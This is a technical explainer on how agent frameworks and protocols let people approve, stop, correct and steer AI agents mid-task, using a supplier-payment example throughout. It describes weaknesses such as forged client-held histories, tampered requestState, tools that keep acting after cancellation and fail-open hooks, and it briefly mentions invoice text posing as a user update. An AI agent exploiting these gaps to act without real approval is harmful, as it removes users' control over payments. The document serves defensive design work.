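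| Run rebuilt from the conversation | Usually the browser | The user, or any program that controls the browser | The browser can send the conversation again | The conversation has to move too |
| Request that stays open | The running process | The process's own code | The question is lost | The host has to forward the question |

### Checkpoints on the server

Eino, a framework for the Go programming language, works much like LangGraph. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, the developer supplies a store and the caller supplies a checkpoint ID. The example store keeps everything in memory, but CloudWeGo recommends shared storage such as Redis for real use, so that the user's answer can go to a different server from the one that sent the question.

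A LangGraph node loses its unfinished work when it pauses. Eino lets a component save its own progress, such as the number of invoices it has processed, and restores it when the run resumes. This avoids repeating earlier steps, but the developer has to decide what to save and write the code that continues from there. Eino also accepts an answer to one question while others stay open, although each component that is still waiting has to raise its interrupt again to keep its state.

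The question put to the user is easier to lose than the run itself. Eino's lower-level `Interrupt` function passes the question to the application but doesn't save it in the checkpoint. If the user switches from a laptop to a phone, the saved run is intact, but the application can only show "Pay Acme Ltd $500?" on the phone if it has kept its own copy.

A framework can also store the decision separately from the run. In Agno's *Resolve a persistent AgentOS approval record*, the application finds the open approval in a database, records the decision there and then continues the run without sending the decision again. This lets the agent's side rely on the operator's database instead of trusting the message that resumes the run.

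### Serialised runs

With OpenAI's Agents SDK, the application holds the paused run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when the model calls a tool that needs approval, the run returns a list of interruptions and a state object. The application approves or rejects each interruption on the state object, then passes the object back to the SDK. If the review might take a while, the application can serialise the state (turn it into data it can store) and load it later. The list also includes payments proposed by nested agents, so the accounting application doesn't need a separate approval screen for each agent.

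OpenAI treats a resumed run as the same run, whereas AG-UI would start a new one. OpenAI's *Running agents* advises resuming from the state rather than sending the approval as a new user message, which would make the turn counts and history wrong.

How safe this design is depends on where the application stores the state. State kept in the application's own database is about as safe as a checkpoint. If the application sends the state to the browser to avoid running a database, anyone who controls the browser could change the payee before sending it back. To catch such changes, the server would need to sign the state before sending it and reject any returned copy whose signature didn't match.

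### Runs rebuilt from the conversation

TanStack's database-free mode follows this design. The browser sends the message history back with the user's decision. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing* warns that the mode also offers no guarantees across restarts or between servers, and that the history "remains client-provided input" even after the server has validated it.

A forged history could contain both a payment that the agent never proposed and the user's approval of it. Vercel's AI SDK, another popular toolkit, also accepts history held by the client. Vercel tightened its checks in *ai@7.0.0-canary.170*, a pre-release from June 2026, which rechecks approvals from that history before running a tool. The SDK's approval rules cover only the tools that it runs itself, so they can't hold back a tool that the model's provider runs on its own servers.

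Genkit, another framework, checks the user's answer against the session history. According to Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, the host can either "respond", which supplies the tool's result directly, or "restart", which runs the original tool again. A restarted call must have exactly the arguments that the model proposed. This prevents a forged request from changing the payee, but it also means the user can't change $500 to $450. To make that change, the user would have to refuse and let the model propose a new call, or the developer would have to send the correction as extra data and write the tool to use it.

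Responding has a different limitation, because the model decides what to do after the user answers. In Genkit's example, the model requests approval for a $50 transfer through a separate `userApproval` tool, and the user's "approved" becomes that tool's result. If another tool makes the payment, that tool needs its own check.

### Requests that stay open

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects agents to applications such as code editors. When an agent needs permission, it sends the application a request and waits for the reply. The reply selects one of the options the agent offered, typically to allow or reject the action once or always. It has no field for changed arguments, so the user can approve $450 only if the agent has offered that amount as an option.

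The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) sensibly forbids an agent from treating an outcome it doesn't understand as approval. In AG-UI, the effect of such an outcome depends on the agent's code. Even in ACP, an approval doesn't prove that the user saw the question, because the host may answer automatically according to the user's settings.

Version 2 of ACP separates the question from the action more clearly by giving the question its own title and description. Version 1 attached every permission request to a tool call. benbrandt, who proposed the change in July 2026, argues that this encouraged agents to write the question into the tool call's title. That could change how the call appeared elsewhere on the screen. For a command, the new format also includes the exact text and the folder where it would run.

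Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK uses a developer-written function, `canUseTool`, instead of a protocol message. The SDK calls it with the tool's name and arguments when no earlier rule has allowed or denied the call. Execution stops until the function returns. The function can allow the call, allow it with different arguments (such as $450) or deny it with a message to the model.

The function can wait indefinitely, but only while its process is running. For longer waits, Anthropic recommends using a hook (code that runs before the tool) that returns the decision `defer`. The process can then exit and resume later from the saved session. If the hook is a separate script, the developer should set `onFailure` to `block`, because otherwise Claude Code carries on with the action when the script crashes.

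Letta, a platform whose SDK has a similar callback, can send approval requests still waiting on its runtime to a new session, which helps a user who closed the application and came back. A successful recovery means only that the runtime has received the command, so the host should keep showing the question until the user answers it.

### How a tool server asks the user through MCP

So far, the agent's own software has shown the question to the user. But the company's bank might run the `transfer_funds` tool on its own server, which the accounting agent reaches through MCP. The bank's server has no access to the user's screen, so it has to send its question through the host. In MCP, this is called elicitation.

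The Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to keep the original call open while the server sent a question back to the host. This was awkward for companies whose servers keep nothing between requests. In MCP's July 2026 release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said the company wanted users to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data, but the old design had made these requests for user input, which MCP calls elicitation, hard to support.

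The new version drops the open call. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call by asking for input, and the host makes the call again with the answer:

1. The host calls `transfer_funds` with Acme Ltd as payee and $500 as the amount.
2. The bank's server returns an `input_required` result with its question and a `requestState`, a piece of text that only the server needs to understand. The call is now over.
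3. The host shows the question. The user changes the amount to $450 and submits the form.
4. The host calls `transfer_funds` again with the original arguments, the user's answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`.
5. The server pays $450 and returns the result.

At the second step, the server's result might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_payment": {
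      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay Acme Ltd this amount?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "amount": { "type": "number", "default": 500, "maximum": 500 }
          },
          "required": ["amount"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "encrypted text"
}
```

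The correction has to go in the answer, not in the tool's arguments, because the server may reject a retry with changed arguments. The bank's code therefore has to use the 450 from the form instead of the 500 from the original call. The schema's `maximum` would catch a user who typed 4,500 by mistake. Both sides should check answers against the schema, but MCP doesn't require either to.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three possible answers:

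| Answer | What the user did | What the bank's server should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `accept` | Submitted the form | Check the contents, then pay |
| `decline` | Explicitly refused | Make no payment and tell the agent |
| `cancel` | Closed the form without choosing | Make no payment, and perhaps ask again later |

This is clearer than AG-UI, which has no status for a refusal, but a developer can easily bring the ambiguity back. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) gives the example of a "Delete 3 files?" prompt with a true-or-false field called `confirmed`. If the user leaves that box unchecked and presses "Submit", the host can send `accept` with `confirmed: false`. Server code that checks only for `accept` would delete the files. For a simple approval, it's better to omit the field.

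Forms in Model Context Protocol must not ask for passwords or payment credentials, because the host can read everything in them. The server has to send the user to a web page instead, and the host must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. An `accept` then means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the host has to retry the call to find out whether they finished. The protocol used to have a completion message, but the July version removed it.

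The server also has to check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request. Otherwise, an attacker could start a request to connect a bank account and send the link to our user. If the user signed in, the server might attach the user's bank account to the attacker's session.

A framework that sits between the tool server and the user interface can forward the server's requests for input to the user. TanStack, for example, turns an MCP server's request into an AG-UI interrupt.

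### Who protects the text that the host carries?

MCP's `requestState` is a small serialised run that the host holds while the user decides. MCP requires servers to assume that an attacker may have written it. Körbächer describes a server that stores "step 1" and a list of files to delete in plain text. A malicious client changes this to "step 2" with a different file, and the server skips the confirmation because "step 2" means it has already asked.

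If the text can affect permissions or what the tool does, the server must protect it against changes. It should also record the user, the original request and an expiry time in the protected part. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the main interface of MCP's Python library does all this automatically. The low-level interface leaves it to the developer.

The library's defaults wouldn't work for our user, though. They allow ten minutes for each answer, and the encryption key disappears when the server process stops. An approval sent the next morning would fail with the error "Invalid or expired requestState". The library gives the same error for tampering, so the host couldn't show the user what had gone wrong. To allow overnight approvals, the bank's developer has to set a longer time limit and give all the servers a shared key that survives restarts.

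### Questions in the middle of a long task

Sometimes the server needs an answer only after it has been working for a while. The bank might spend an hour on fraud checks and then ask about the account number. MCP handles this with an optional extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The server returns a task ID instead of a result, and the host periodically checks the task's status. If the status is `input_required`, the response contains the open questions, and the host sends the answers in a separate update without repeating the original call.

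Each question has a key that the server can't reuse during the task, so if the host resends the user's "yes" about the account number, the server can ignore it. An A2A agent might apply it to the next question. The server can also accept some answers before others. In the extension's example, the answer doesn't match the form, which asks for a field called `name` while the host sends one called `input`.

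The server holds the task, so the task can survive a restart of the host if the host has saved the task's ID. MCP has no request that lists a user's tasks. This prevents one caller from discovering another's tasks, but a user on a new device depends on the host having saved the ID. The server can also delete a task after a set time. In the documentation's example this is one hour, so a user who returned later than that would get an error.

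### Two people answer at once, or one approval arrives twice

Suppose the user approves a $450 payment from a laptop just as a manager refuses it from a phone. If the run is kept in a server checkpoint, both answers may reach the agent, and Khan's tests of LangGraph showed that simultaneous resumes can carry out an action more than once. A serialised run has the same weakness if two servers load the same copy. In ACP, each request gets only one reply, so the host has to choose between the two answers before replying.

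With an MCP task, the server should ignore any answer to a question after the first, but it may still acknowledge receiving it. Unless the host checked the task again, the manager's phone could show that the server had received the refusal while the payment went ahead. Outside tasks, an MCP server that ties `requestState` to the user will reject the manager's answer. Genkit's guide gives no rule for conflicting answers.

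A database gives developers a fairly simple way to handle two people answering the same question. The application records the question as "pending" and changes it to "approved" or "refused" only if it is still pending. The second person to answer then gets a message that somebody else has already decided.

A repeated approval needs a similar check. According to MCP, an expiry time and a link to the original request limit reuse but don't prevent it. For something like a payment, the server must keep its own record of which approvals it has used. Körbächer suggests putting a unique ID in the protected text and invalidating it on first use.

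The payment reference that lets the bank ignore repeats is still the final safeguard against paying twice, but it must be tied to the pending action. If the software creates a new reference for each approval, the bank will treat two approvals of one invoice as two separate payments.

### The supplier's bank details change during the wait

The user approves "Acme Ltd, $450" on Friday. Over the weekend, someone changes Acme's bank account in the supplier database, and on Monday the tool looks up the account and pays into the new one. The change may be legitimate or fraudulent. None of the four designs detects it, because even a perfectly preserved run has no record of changes made outside it.

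Some toolkits make the problem easier to handle. Genkit lists actions that need a "fresh environment check" among the uses for interrupts, and when it restarts a tool, the tool's code can look up the account again. But the developer still has to write the code that compares this account with the one the user approved.

MCP's Python library can do something close to this if the developer uses its built-in way of asking questions. It ties each answer to the exact question the user saw and asks again if the question has changed. If the question is "Pay $450 to Acme's account ending 4471?", a new account number changes the question, so Friday's answer no longer counts. The library's documentation advises against building questions from changing data, because a question that contained the current time would never match its answer. An account number that changes once would cause only one extra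 question.

In other toolkits, the developer can include the account number in the tool call's arguments, show it to the user, and have the tool compare it with the one in the database just before paying. If the two numbers differ, the tool should ask the user again.

A saved conversation can also mislead the model after a long wait. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code resumes a session, it replays the text that hooks added during earlier turns and doesn't run those hooks again. If a hook inserted Acme's account number on Friday and the number changed over the weekend, the model would still see the old one on Monday. Hooks that run at the start of a session run again when it resumes, so they're a better place for information that may change.

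### New code arrives before the answer

Operators often update their software while runs are waiting. If the new version renames a field, the saved run may fail to load, which is annoying but safe. It is worse if the update changes what a field means, because the run can then resume with a wrong value. For example, if the old `transfer_funds` tool took amounts in dollars and the new one takes cents, a saved payment of 450 is still valid, but Acme receives $4.50 instead of $450.

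HumanLayer, which makes tools for getting approvals from people, recommends putting a version number in the saved state and keeping the old formats until every waiting request has finished. With a version number, the new code could convert 450 dollars to 45,000 cents or ask the user again. Körbächer also recommends stopping the server that sent the question, as a test, and checking that an updated one can take over. The servers need to keep their old encryption keys for as long as people may still answer.

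TanStack attaches a format version and a fingerprint of the answer's schema to some of its questions. If the browser doesn't recognise the version, it displays the question without any buttons. This prevents the user from answering, but it also keeps an answer from reaching code that would misread it. MCP's Python library repeats the question if the update has changed the question's wording or schema. Neither check would catch the cents example if the developer had changed only the payment code.

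An open request is lost if the update requires the operator to restart the process holding it. The agent would then have to restart from its last saved point and ask the question again.

### Nobody ever answers

A question can also go unanswered. Anthropic's `canUseTool` function waits indefinitely, and ACP's rules for permission requests set no deadline. LangGraph's saved threads can wait for months. AG-UI lets an agent set an expiry time, and MCP recommends a short one for `requestState`.

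The agent also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds in time. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends that the software "fail closed if review times out", meaning it blocks the action. This is surely right for payments too. The timeout should also close the approval request, because otherwise a late click could release a payment that the agent had already reported as refused.

An MCP server that does anything before asking for input needs its own timer, because the host may never reply and MCP forbids servers to assume that it will. If the bank's server sets aside $500 while it waits, it has to release the money itself when the timer runs out.

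Reminders would prevent some of these cases. Anthropic's SDK can run a hook that sends a Slack message, an email or a phone notification when the agent is waiting. When a question expires, the host should tell the user that Acme hasn't been paid, since they may have forgotten that the agent asked.

### Durable workflow engines

Businesses had to manage slow approvals long before AI agents existed, and many used durable workflow engines such as Temporal. The developer writes a process as ordinary code, and the engine records the result of each step. After a crash, the engine reruns the code but uses the recorded results for finished steps, so the process returns to where it was without repeating them. The same method lets a process wait for a person without occupying a server.

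These engines now work with agent toolkits. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* runs each model call as a separate step with its own time limit and retry rules. Once the engine has recorded the model's proposal to pay $500, a restart reuses it instead of calling the model again and getting a proposal that might differ. Restate, a similar engine, advertises approvals that may take "minutes or months". Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists holding work in a durable workflow as one of several ways to wait for approval.

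An engine takes more work to learn and run than a checkpoint table, so it makes most sense for a company that already uses one or whose agents do a lot of slow, expensive work. Transfers still need a payment reference, because a badly timed crash can make the engine repeat one. Code updates also need particular care, because the engine replays the new code against a record that the old code produced.

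## Can a user stop a run that has not asked for input?

A user can usually stop an agent from starting new steps, but may not be able to stop a step already in progress. Suppose the operator requires approval only for transfers above $1,000. The accounting agent can pay Acme's $500 invoice without asking, so a user who remembers the discount while the agent is working has to interrupt it.

When an agent pauses at an interrupt or a static breakpoint, it stops at a point someone chose in advance, and the software has saved what it needs to continue. A user's stop can come while the agent is partway through a sentence or a bank transfer, and it leaves no question to answer later. TanStack's *RunStatus* gives a planned pause the status `interrupted` and no finishing time, because the run can still continue, and gives an explicit cancellation the status `aborted`.

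### What a stop button may do

A button labelled "Stop" could do any of four things:

| What the button does | What it stops | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closes the connection | Updates to the user's screen | The whole run |
| Asks the server to cancel | The run, once the server acts on the request | The current step |
| Ends the model's generation | The text or tool call the model is writing | Tools that are already running |
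| Halts a running tool | The tool's code | A request that the bank has already received |

These happen in different programs, often on different machines, so one doesn't cause the next unless a developer has connected them.

Closing the connection is the weakest way to stop a run, though the easiest to build. Because a host can't send anything during an AG-UI run, the protocol has no standard way to request a cancellation. If the host disconnects, the agent "may have kept going", but the host never receives the rest. AG-UI calls this a truncated run. The host can't rejoin the stream. According to AG-UI's *HTTP + Server-Sent Events*, trying again means starting a new run, so two runs could end up paying the same invoice.

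AG-UI's JavaScript library has an `abortRun()` function. AG-UI's *AbstractAgent* describes it only as "Cancels the current agent execution" and doesn't explain whether the server stops too. The function returns nothing, so the host can't find out from the call. A developer who puts it behind a stop button should check the server's logs to see whether the run stops there.

To cancel reliably, the server needs a separate address for cancellation requests. The AG-UI server software from trpc-group, an open-source project, has one called `/cancel`, which takes the thread and run IDs. "200 OK" means that the server has triggered the cancellation or passed the signal to another machine. "404 Not Found" usually means that the run has already finished or that the IDs don't match. The host shouldn't show "Stopped" in either of these 404 cases, because if the run involves a payment, the money may have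 gone if the run has finished, and the agent may still be working if the IDs don't match.

A run can also continue after a cancellation is accepted. TanStack's *requestRunCancel* records the user's request but doesn't change the run's status, because only the software driving the agent can detect when it has stopped. In Agno, cancelling marks the run, which stops once the current step completes, so if that step is the $500 transfer to Acme, the money is still sent.

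When the agent's side stops a run on purpose, AG-UI requires it to report the outcome `cancelled`, added in version 1.0. The host must not present the run as a success or a failure. An older host treats this outcome as a success, as it does an unfamiliar interrupt, so its user could press "Stop" and then see the job reported as complete.

### Work that continues after a stop

Even the model's output doesn't stop at once. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted requests on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Across 18 trials, 170 tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) reached the receiving program after the abort because they were already in a queue. That average of about nine per trial could be enough to complete a short tool call, so a framework should discard any call that arrives after a stop. When the model was still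 processing a long prompt, the server took 3.2 seconds before it could start the replacement request.

The NVIDIA researchers changed vLLM to attach a version number to each piece of work and block output from abandoned versions. No tokens from abandoned versions got through, and the time to stop the old work fell from 3.2 seconds to 0.13 seconds. The change covers only the model, and the researchers leave outside actions, such as payments, to the agent's own software.

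Agent frameworks often fail to stop a tool that is already running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using scripted workflows that recorded when each tool took effect. Developers often run a tool in a separate thread so that it doesn't block the rest of the program. In every framework where Khan could test this setup, the tool could take effect after the caller had been told it was cancelled, because the program had stopped waiting for the thread without stopping the thread itself. In several frameworks, a tool could also take effect after it had timed out. One framework didn't allow its built-in timeout on a tool it couldn't cancel, which is better because the developer learns about the problem before the tool takes effect.

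Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through and that rejects actions from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. It works only if no tool can bypass it, and it can't reverse a payment it allowed a moment before the user pressed "Stop".

### Cancelling a remote agent's task

If a payments company's agent is making the transfer, the accounting agent can send it a `CancelTask` request with the task's ID. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the remote agent attempts the cancellation, but "success is not guaranteed". The agent may not support cancelling at that stage, or the task may already have ended. If it has ended, the request returns a `TaskNotCancelableError`. Otherwise, the reply contains the updated task, and the accounting application should show "Stopping" until the state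 is `CANCELED`. Even then, the application should check whether any money was sent before the cancellation.

If an assistant gives a task to a purchasing agent, which in turn gives one to a payment agent, a request to cancel the first task reaches the payment agent only if the purchasing agent sends its own `CancelTask`.

Stopping a task is also more final than answering its request for input, because a cancelled task can't restart. The accounting agent has to create a new task to pay $450.

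### The user presses stop after the money has gone

The worst moment to stop is after the bank has accepted a transfer but before the agent has recorded it:

1. The model proposes paying Acme $500, and the framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The payment tool sends the transfer, and the bank accepts it.
3. The user presses "Stop". The server abandons the tool call before saving the bank's confirmation.
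4. The screen shows "Stopped". The checkpoint contains a proposed payment with no result.

What happens next depends on how the work continues:

| Next step | What Acme receives |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody does anything | $500, although the user thinks the payment stopped |
| The framework continues from the checkpoint and reuses the payment reference | $500, because the bank ignores the repeat |
| The framework continues from the checkpoint with a new reference | $1,000 |
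| The user types "Pay them $450 instead", and the agent makes a new payment | $950 |

In AG-UI, the run after a cancelled one is an ordinary new run, not a resume, so the protocol does not trigger an automatic replay. Somebody's code still has to supply the missing result for the tool call. It would be safer to write that the outcome is unknown, include the saved payment reference, and have the software check with the bank before it allows another transfer. The obvious text, "Cancelled by the user", would lead the model to treat the $500 as unpaid.

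Agno finishes the current step before stopping, which makes this case much less likely because the agent can record the bank's confirmation first. I expect most operators would prefer that for a single payment. It's a poor fit for a step that deletes thousands of files one after another, because the deletions continue after the operator asks to stop. Agno also used to lose the record of some cancelled runs. Since June 2026, it has saved them in the database, according to Agno's *Persist cancelled runs across agents, teams, and workflows* (2026), so the operator can look there for the missing $500.

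### A new message during a run

Often the user wants to correct the agent rather than stop it. For example, they might type "Make it $450" while the agent is still working on the $500 payment. LangChain's *Double texting* lists four ways to handle this. All four are features of LangChain's commercial deployment product, not of open-source LangGraph, where developers have to build their own.

| Option | The run in progress | The new message | Effect on the payment |
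| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enqueue (the default) | Finishes | Waits its turn | The $500 may go out before the agent reads the correction |
| Reject | Finishes | Fails with an error | The $500 may go out, but the host can warn the user |
| Interrupt | Halts and keeps its progress | Continues from that point | The transfer may have started without a recorded result |
| Rollback | Halts and loses its progress | Starts afresh | The agent has no record of a transfer that may have gone out |

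The default suits a chatbot, where a second message is usually an afterthought, but it is wrong for a correction to a payment. With "reject", the host receives a "409 Conflict" error, as LangChain's example shows, and the first run continues. The user still hasn't stopped the run, but a well-designed host would at least make that clear.

The "interrupt" option stops a run at whatever point it has reached, and LangChain warns developers that they may have to clean up tool calls that started but didn't finish. The option has little to do with the `interrupt()` function, which developers use to ask a planned question.

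"Rollback" is the most dangerous option for payments, though it sounds the safest. Like forking, it reverts the agent's records but not the bank's. It also removes the message that started the run, so when the user sends "Make it $450", the agent no longer has the original request to pay Acme. According to LangChain's older guide, rollback also deletes the first run from the database, and nobody can restart it. An operator who chooses rollback should keep a separate log of payments.

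The user sees the same text box in all four cases. The operator or developer picks the option, and whether the user sees an explanation of it depends on the host.

### Steering

Steering means sending a message to an agent while it works. The agent takes the message into account at its next step, and the run continues. It's most useful for coding agents, whose runs are long and whose users can watch the changes appear.

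Codex resends the conversation with each request to the model, so the software can add a user's steering message to the next request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is changing an API, the set of functions that other programs call, when the user asks it to keep the API and change only the code behind it. If the agent is running a long test, the message waits until the test ends. Files the agent has already changed stay changed, and the model has to work out which ones to restore.

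Users who can't steer a run stop it and start again. In one month of records from a coding agent, Zhang and colleagues found 751 aborted turns followed by a new task, including 24 in the busiest two minutes. They replayed those two minutes on their own servers. With ordinary aborts, the servers delivered 40,499 tokens of abandoned work, and only three of the nine final requests produced any output, compared with all nine in their modified version.

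If the software checks for new messages only after running the model's tool calls, it won't read "Make it $450" until the payment has gone through. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks a queue of user messages after every event, including each piece of the model's reasoning. A correction that arrives while the model is still reasoning can take effect before the payment.

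If the agent has already acted, the system decides how far back to go. It sorts actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | If it conflicts with the new instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes nothing | Reading the invoice | Keep it |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Undo it exactly |
| Compensable | Emailing the supplier | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | A settled payment | The agent can't fully satisfy the instruction |

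The total loss from a correction is the effort of repairing past actions plus the value of the discarded work. The system finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and returns to the point just before it. Returning to a later point would keep the conflicting action, and returning to an earlier one would discard more work without reducing the repairs. Under these assumptions, this rule minimizes the total loss.

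In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this method matched the quality of starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. The tasks were 12 to 15 steps long and the tools were simulated, so the runs did not show whether corrections would confuse real suppliers. The method relies on a language model to judge whether an old action conflicts with the new request. Once it finds a conflict, it reverses or compensates for every reversible action after that point, even an email that is still accurate.

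The broader argument is more convincing than the particular algorithm. Even a cleverer agent can't unsend a payment, so the later an agent takes its irreversible steps, the more useful corrections a user can make. The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests, since Acme might agree to refund $50, though that decision is Acme's.

### How well do models handle changed instructions?

Even when a message arrives in time, the model still has to act on it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before answering in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They let each model solve a mathematics or programming problem, then cut its reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of the way through. At the cut, they demanded an immediate answer, asked the model to hurry, or supplied a correction it needed to answer correctly.

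Each kind of interruption caused a different failure. Some models told to answer immediately kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times its usual length. Some told to hurry stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%. Corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. In about 80% of the errors that followed corrections made 30% of the way through, the model treated the new information as possibly wrong and often went back to the original version of the problem.

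The researchers inserted a sentence in the model's own voice stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder problems. Agent developers should be careful with this method, because a malicious invoice could contain text that looks like an update. Only the software that received the user's message should add the confirmation.

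The models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and solved self-contained problems without tools. The researchers had to insert text into the middle of the model's reasoning, which commercial services don't allow. Steering normally adds a message between steps, which is less disruptive.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. It gave six models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a map. About 60% of the way through, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions.

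The interruption shouldn't be blamed for all the failures. The comparison runs never received the new information, so the study can't separate trouble with the interruption from trouble with the task itself. In the same setting, only one to five of the 165 tasks per model succeeded without the message and failed with it. The researchers also suggest that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, because DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages (20.6%) than with two (21.2%), but that difference is a single task. The models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

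In one of the failures, the user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. The agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old address in the form, so its answer described the wrong journey. An agent in the accounting application could similarly reply "I'll make it $450" and submit a form that contains $500. Showing the call's arguments also helps here, if the software holds the call long enough for the user to read them.

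## At what point in a task should an agent stop and ask?

Every question takes some of the user's attention, but a mistake the user finds late can mean redoing a lot of work. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too often. Ideally, an agent asks only when the value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks.

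Suppose the accounting agent is entering six invoices into a payment batch and won't send any money until the batch is complete. It enters the wrong currency for the second invoice and repeats the mistake on the remaining four. If the user checks only at the end, they will find five wrong entries. Checking after every entry would catch the mistake at once, but would take the user about as much work as entering the invoices by hand.

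### A formula for timing the checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. The participants usually confirmed whether the result was right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong by reading through the history from the start, corrected the agent, and then waited while it redid the work. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

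The formula adds up the time for these steps. If every step takes the same time, it is:

```
T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j)
        + Σ P(first error at m) × [ (m − i) × diagnose + correct
                                    + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1) ]
```

Here `T(i, j)` is the expected remaining time if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*. `V` is the shortest expected time from a given step onwards, and the sum covers every step *m* between the two checks where the first error could occur. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance of no error is *p*^(*j* − *i*), and the chance that the first error is at step *m* is *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*). An algorithm starts from the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point. The accuracy and times can also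 vary from step to step.

For the six invoices, we use the values from one of the paper's simulations: 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to diagnose each step, 10 seconds to redo each step, and 91% accuracy per step. The table leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt and for typing a correction, since neither affects the best schedule. We also assume that the agent gets the work right the second time.

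| What goes wrong | Check only at the end | Check after the third invoice and at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The second invoice | 76 seconds | 46 seconds |
| The fifth invoice | 55 seconds | 56 seconds |

In the second row, the user who checks only at the end spends 10 seconds confirming, 6 diagnosing, 50 waiting for the agent to redo five entries, and 10 confirming again. With the earlier check, the agent redoes only two entries.

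With six invoices, the extra check hardly matters: averaged over all possible errors, including repeated ones, the formula gives 40 seconds with it and 42 with a check only at the end. With twelve, checking after every fourth invoice is best and takes 78 seconds on average, compared with 116 for a single check at the end and 147 for checking every entry.

The formula relies on four stated assumptions:

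- Each result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so they have to review the steps in order.
- An error affects the steps after it.
- Once the user has verified a step, everything before it counts as correct.

It also assumes that the user notices any error when they check, but participants missed an error in 5 of the first study's 40 trials. More importantly for payments, it assumes that the agent can redo any step, which is true of an entry in a batch but not of a transfer. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is, but leave this to future work.

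### What the experiment compared

The researchers then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent on three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Each person did each task twice with different content, once with the formula's checks and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and the position of its error, so only the timing of the checks differed.

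Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. The time fell by 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. The checks saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, while seven preferred checking at the end.

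The 13.54% figure probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every trial in the paired comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers used, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and extra checks only slow those runs down. The experiment also didn't compare the schedule with other ways of placing intermediate checks, such as asking before risky actions.

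The researchers ran simulations comparing the formula with checks placed at random. The best random policy used the same number of checks on average and was only slightly slower. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks, without calculating exactly where to put them.

The number of checks should fall as agents improve. In the simulated 16-step image task, the formula puts a check after nearly every step when the agent's accuracy per step is 70% or lower, but only at the end when it is 99%. The researchers based their accuracy rates on agents from 2025, and newer agents need fewer routine checks. But a more accurate agent still can't know about a discount that only the user has heard of.

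### Which questions can wait?

Unlike a check for mistakes in finished work, a clarifying question gets the agent information it is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly that information becomes less useful during a run. They removed a piece of information from each task's instructions, then supplied it at a fixed point in the run without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks using tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code).

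| When the information arrived | Missing goal, tool tasks | Missing data source, tool tasks | Missing goal, code repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool tasks, an agent that didn't know what to produce needed to find out almost immediately. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway. According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

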